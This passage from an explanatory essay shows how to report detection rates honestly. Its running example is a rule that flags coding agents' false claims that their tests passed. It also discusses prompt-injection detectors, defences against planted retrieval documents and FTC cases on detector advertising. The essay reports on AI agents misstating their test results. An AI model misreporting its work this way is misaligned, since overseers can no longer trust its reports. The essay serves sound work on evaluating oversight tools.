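| Independently written cases | "The rule flagged 14 of 40 false claims that two colleagues wrote without seeing it." | "The rule catches 35% of our agents' false claims." |
| Planted faults that pass admissibility tests | "The rule flagged 45 of 60 real transcripts after a colleague deleted the test run, and 0 of 60 after a colleague emptied the test file." | "The rule catches 38% of false claims in real transcripts." |
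| Held-out sources | "On two projects that played no part in writing the rule, it flagged 18 of 30 and 5 of 25 false claims." | "The rule catches 42% of false claims on new projects." |
| A random sample from use | "In September 2026, the rule flagged an estimated 50% of our agents' false claims about tests (95% interval 32% to 73%)." | "The rule catches half of the false claims that coding agents make." |

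The percentages in the right-hand column are calculated correctly. For example, 45 of 120 planted faults is 38%. But that figure depends on the colleague's choice to plant 60 faults of each kind. With 80 deletions and 40 emptied files, the same rule would have scored 50%. The two held-out projects gave 60% and 20%, so their average of 42% is a poor guide to a third project. Estimating a detection rate requires a random sample from actual use, and the estimate applies only to the population sampled.

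Planted faults belong in the third row only if they pass tests like those in CatchBench. Results on sets that don't pass, such as the two that Zhao and colleagues call "mechanism diagnostics", belong with the fixtures in the first row. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants false information in an agent's customer-service work, also requires that evidence against the information can reach the agent before the agent relies on it. Otherwise, the agent may have done nothing wrong by believing the information, and a tester could record a miss when the detector had nothing to flag.

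### Rewriting "100% detection"

If the engineer has only her 40 fixtures, she could write:

> Version 1 of the rule flagged all 40 transcripts that its author wrote to match it. These transcripts check that the rule runs as designed. Nobody has measured how many of our agents' false claims the rule catches, or how often it flags harmless transcripts.

"Detection" has become "flagged", because nothing was hidden in transcripts she wrote herself. "100%" has become "all 40", which shows the size of the test and doesn't look like a rate. The most important addition is "that its author wrote to match it", which lets a reader work out that a perfect score was almost certain. She names the version because the result may not hold once somebody edits the rule.

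The last sentence makes clear that nobody has measured the rate. A vaguer warning, such as "results may vary in practice", would suggest that the real rate is near 100%, and her fixtures are not evidence of that.

The larger company that adopted her rule has a field estimate, which scales up the misses that reviewers found in a random sample. It could write:

> In September 2026, version 1 of the rule flagged an estimated 50% of the transcripts in which our agents falsely claimed that their tests had passed (95% confidence interval 32% to 73%). It also flagged about 0.2% of harmless transcripts, and 200 of its 500 flags were false alarms. Reviewers read every flagged transcript and a random 2,000 of the 99,500 others, without knowing which ones the rule had flagged.

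A percentage is now appropriate because it describes a defined population. The month and "our agents" identify that population, and "transcripts in which" identifies the unit. "Estimated" and the interval are needed because the reviewers read only a sample of the unflagged transcripts. The false-positive rate comes from the same month and the same version of the rule, so readers can see how often the rule that caught 50% also raised false alarms. The last sentence explains how the company found the misses. Without it, a reader might suspect that the reviewers had read only flagged transcripts.

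The company can keep the 40 fixtures for testing new versions, but it shouldn't combine their results with the 50%. That would recreate the earlier mixed score, in which easy cases hide the misses.

### Putting the limitation beside the number

People who copy a number into a slide, table or advertisement rarely copy the appendix, so a limitation has to be in the same sentence as the number or the next one. When space is short, the engineer can write "40 of 40 fixtures pass" and the larger company can write "caught about half (32% to 73%) in September".

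When a fixture fails, a count that states what the fixtures are for is also better than a percentage. An engineer who reads "39 of 40 regression fixtures pass" knows that something which used to work has broken, while "97.5%" looks like an excellent score. A percentage can also end up in a table next to another detector's 50% on real transcripts. Readers will compare the two, and the detector tested on real transcripts will look worse even though its test was better.

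Shaikh (2026) mostly gets this right in *FORGE*. FORGE is a system of language-model agents that builds small web applications with known security flaws, attacks them, and writes detection rules from records of the attacks. Shaikh measured what share of the values in each rule, such as web addresses and commands, appear word for word in those records. A high share shows that the language model didn't make the values up. But the system wrote the rules from the same records, so a rule could score perfectly and still miss a new attack. In the paragraph that reports the result, Shaikh writes that the measure concerns the rules' structural quality, "not detection efficacy".

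Shaikh also ran 392 of the rules on 1,000 artificial harmless web requests, and 93.4% of the rules matched none of them. Shaikh reports this figure in the abstract and says in the same sentence that the requests were synthetic. A rule that never fires would also pass this test, which, as Shaikh explains, measures only how well the rules avoid false alarms. Shaikh says that finding out whether they catch attacks still requires a replay-based evaluation in a SIEM, a system that collects a company's logs and runs detection rules on them.

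Shaikh is less careful in the introduction, claiming that the deeper attacks produce enough information for "high-precision detection rules", but nobody can calculate precision without counting true positives. Someone who read only the introduction would come away with a claim that Shaikh avoids in the results.

### A score with too little about its cases

Many published scores come with less information than this. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed six published systems alongside an audit of their own prompt-injection detector. The developers of those systems gave the size of their test sets and named the sources, but didn't document the records' origins in more detail. Only three of the six reported a usable false-positive rate.

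One of the six is MCP-Guard, which combines a scanner for fixed text patterns, a trained classifier and a language model that judges the remaining cases. The paper reports that the classifier reached an accuracy of 96.01% on 5,258 samples, a balanced subset of a generated benchmark with 70,448 records. Readers can't tell how many of the 5,258 samples are variants of the same text, so they can't judge how uncertain the accuracy figure is.

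MCP-Guard is also one of two systems in the review with no reported false-positive rate. If the 96.01% was measured on equal numbers of malicious and harmless samples, it is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless samples that the classifier did not flag. The false-positive rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 8%, and the detection rate from 92% to 100%. If 0.6% of inputs in actual use were attacks, the same as the rate of false claims at the larger company, precision could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

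None of this means the score is wrong. A test on thousands of generated samples can show that a classifier handles more than a few hand-picked cases, and poor documentation is common. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found it in their own test set. A fair summary of MCP-Guard's 96.01% would name the benchmark it was measured on in the same sentence. The figure shouldn't be read as the share of real attacks that a company would catch.

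### Two cases before the FTC

Sellers of detectors can get into legal trouble for claims that go beyond their evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against the scanner company Evolv in 2024 and the software company Workado in 2025. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

Workado sold a detector of AI-written text and advertised an accuracy of 98.3%. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado hadn't built the model behind it. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT. They tested it on texts from outside the training data and published the results:

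| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy on academic text |
| 74.5% | Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught |

Workado advertised the 98.3% figure, although it promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. It also claimed that the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which the FTC disputes. Unlike the engineer's 100%, the 98.3% was a real test result, but it applied to a different population. More relevant figures for Workado's customers were already public, and Workado had run no tests of its own on their kind of text.

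The FTC itself then confused two of the figures when it announced the proposed settlement, describing the accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent", and an official compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, 53.2% is a detection rate and 74.5% is the accuracy. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model did not flag about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half of them. The coin comparison is fair only as a measure of whether AI-written text will be caught, which is how the complaint uses it.

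Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may not make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, by methods that their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Workado has to keep records of:

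- the test protocol and the reasons for its methods and measures;
- the test data, its sources, and how the cases divide between classes;
- how the processing of the test data differs from that of the training data;
- what it did to prevent overlap between the two;
- why the test data suits the expected use;
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices (tables of the four possible outcomes).

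The engineer could supply most of this for her 40 transcripts, but she could not explain why they suit the expected use.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the FTC declined because it considered the duty to hold evidence sufficient. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence on Workado's product pages within a day of making a claim, which would have put the evidence close to the number. The final order has no such provision, although its definitions still refer to one.

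Evolv sells scanners that screen people for weapons as they enter schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv deceptively advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons and ignoring harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Each of Evolv's claims may have been achievable at some setting, but a buyer needed to know the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

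*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises a second charge. Evolv had promoted a research centre's report as validation by a "fully independent third party", but the FTC alleged that the company had helped to design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version and withheld a 52-page version, which showed that the scanner caught only 58% of knives. According to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, the test report recommended full transparency to potential customers.

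The court order, included in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), uses almost the same standard of evidence as Workado's. It covers Evolv's claims about detection, accuracy, false alarms and "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv (2024) disagreed with the allegations and pointed out that the FTC hadn't challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology.

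Neither order sets a minimum score or prescribes a test design. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that evidence for AI performance claims will probably have to include information about a model's training and testing, but that the standards are still unsettled. The orders bind only these two companies and concern what a company tells its customers, so they wouldn't apply to an engineer's internal report.

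### Claims without field data

An early project may have no users to sample from and nobody to read transcripts, so it may not be able to produce an estimate like the larger company's, which took 2,500 transcripts. It can still release a detector with a report like the first rewritten one, which uses only the test the engineer had already run. Similarly, Workado's order lets it keep selling its detector without advertising an accuracy figure.

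A detector with an unknown detection rate can still be useful, because a reviewer can check each flag and act on the correct ones. But a week without flags may still contain false claims that the rule missed. If the company wants to stop reading transcripts when the rule flags nothing, it needs to know what share of false claims the rule misses.

Even a small sample helps with that. If the engineer's company draws 200 transcripts at random and 5% are true cases, reviewers will find about 10. If the rule flags 4 of these, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 17% to 69%. That is too wide for comparing detectors, but even the upper end is too low to justify relying on the rule alone. A single confirmed miss would also have disproved the claim of "100% detection".

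### Questions to ask about a detection claim

A reader can ask these questions in order and often stop early. With the engineer's "100% detection", the third answer settles the matter.

1. What does the number count? Accuracy, precision and the share of rules without false alarms are not detection rates. *Where the Numbers Come From* includes the scored unit and the targets among the things an evaluation should identify.
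2. Did the detector do the work? A guardrail is a filter around a language model, and the model may refuse a harmful request without it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) takes its title from a guardrail's own share of the refusals credited to it. If testers counted all refusals together, the result may not even demonstrate that the guardrail works.
3. Where did the true cases come from? If somebody wrote or generated them, the result is a demonstration, and a weaker one if the writer knew the rules.
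4. Who labelled the cases, and what could they see? If the detector's own output decided which cases were true, the result is at most a demonstration. If the reviewers could see the flags, the rate is probably too high.
5. Did anyone adjust the detector after seeing its results on these cases? If so, the result demonstrates that the adjustment worked. The same applies if the developers tried several versions or thresholds on the test set and reported the best.
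6. Which population did the testers sample, and when? If they sampled none, they have a demonstration. If they sampled a different population from the reader's, they have a rate for that population, and for the reader's own cases it only demonstrates that the detector can work.
7. How many independent true cases were there, and how wide is the interval? A small number makes a rate imprecise but doesn't turn it into a demonstration.
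8. What was the false-positive rate at the same threshold? Without it, a reader can't rule out that the detector flags nearly everything. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reviews defences against planted documents in the collections that language models search, and 12 of them come with no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. A reader who gets an answer can multiply the rate by the number of harmless cases per month and compare the result with what the reviewers have time to read.
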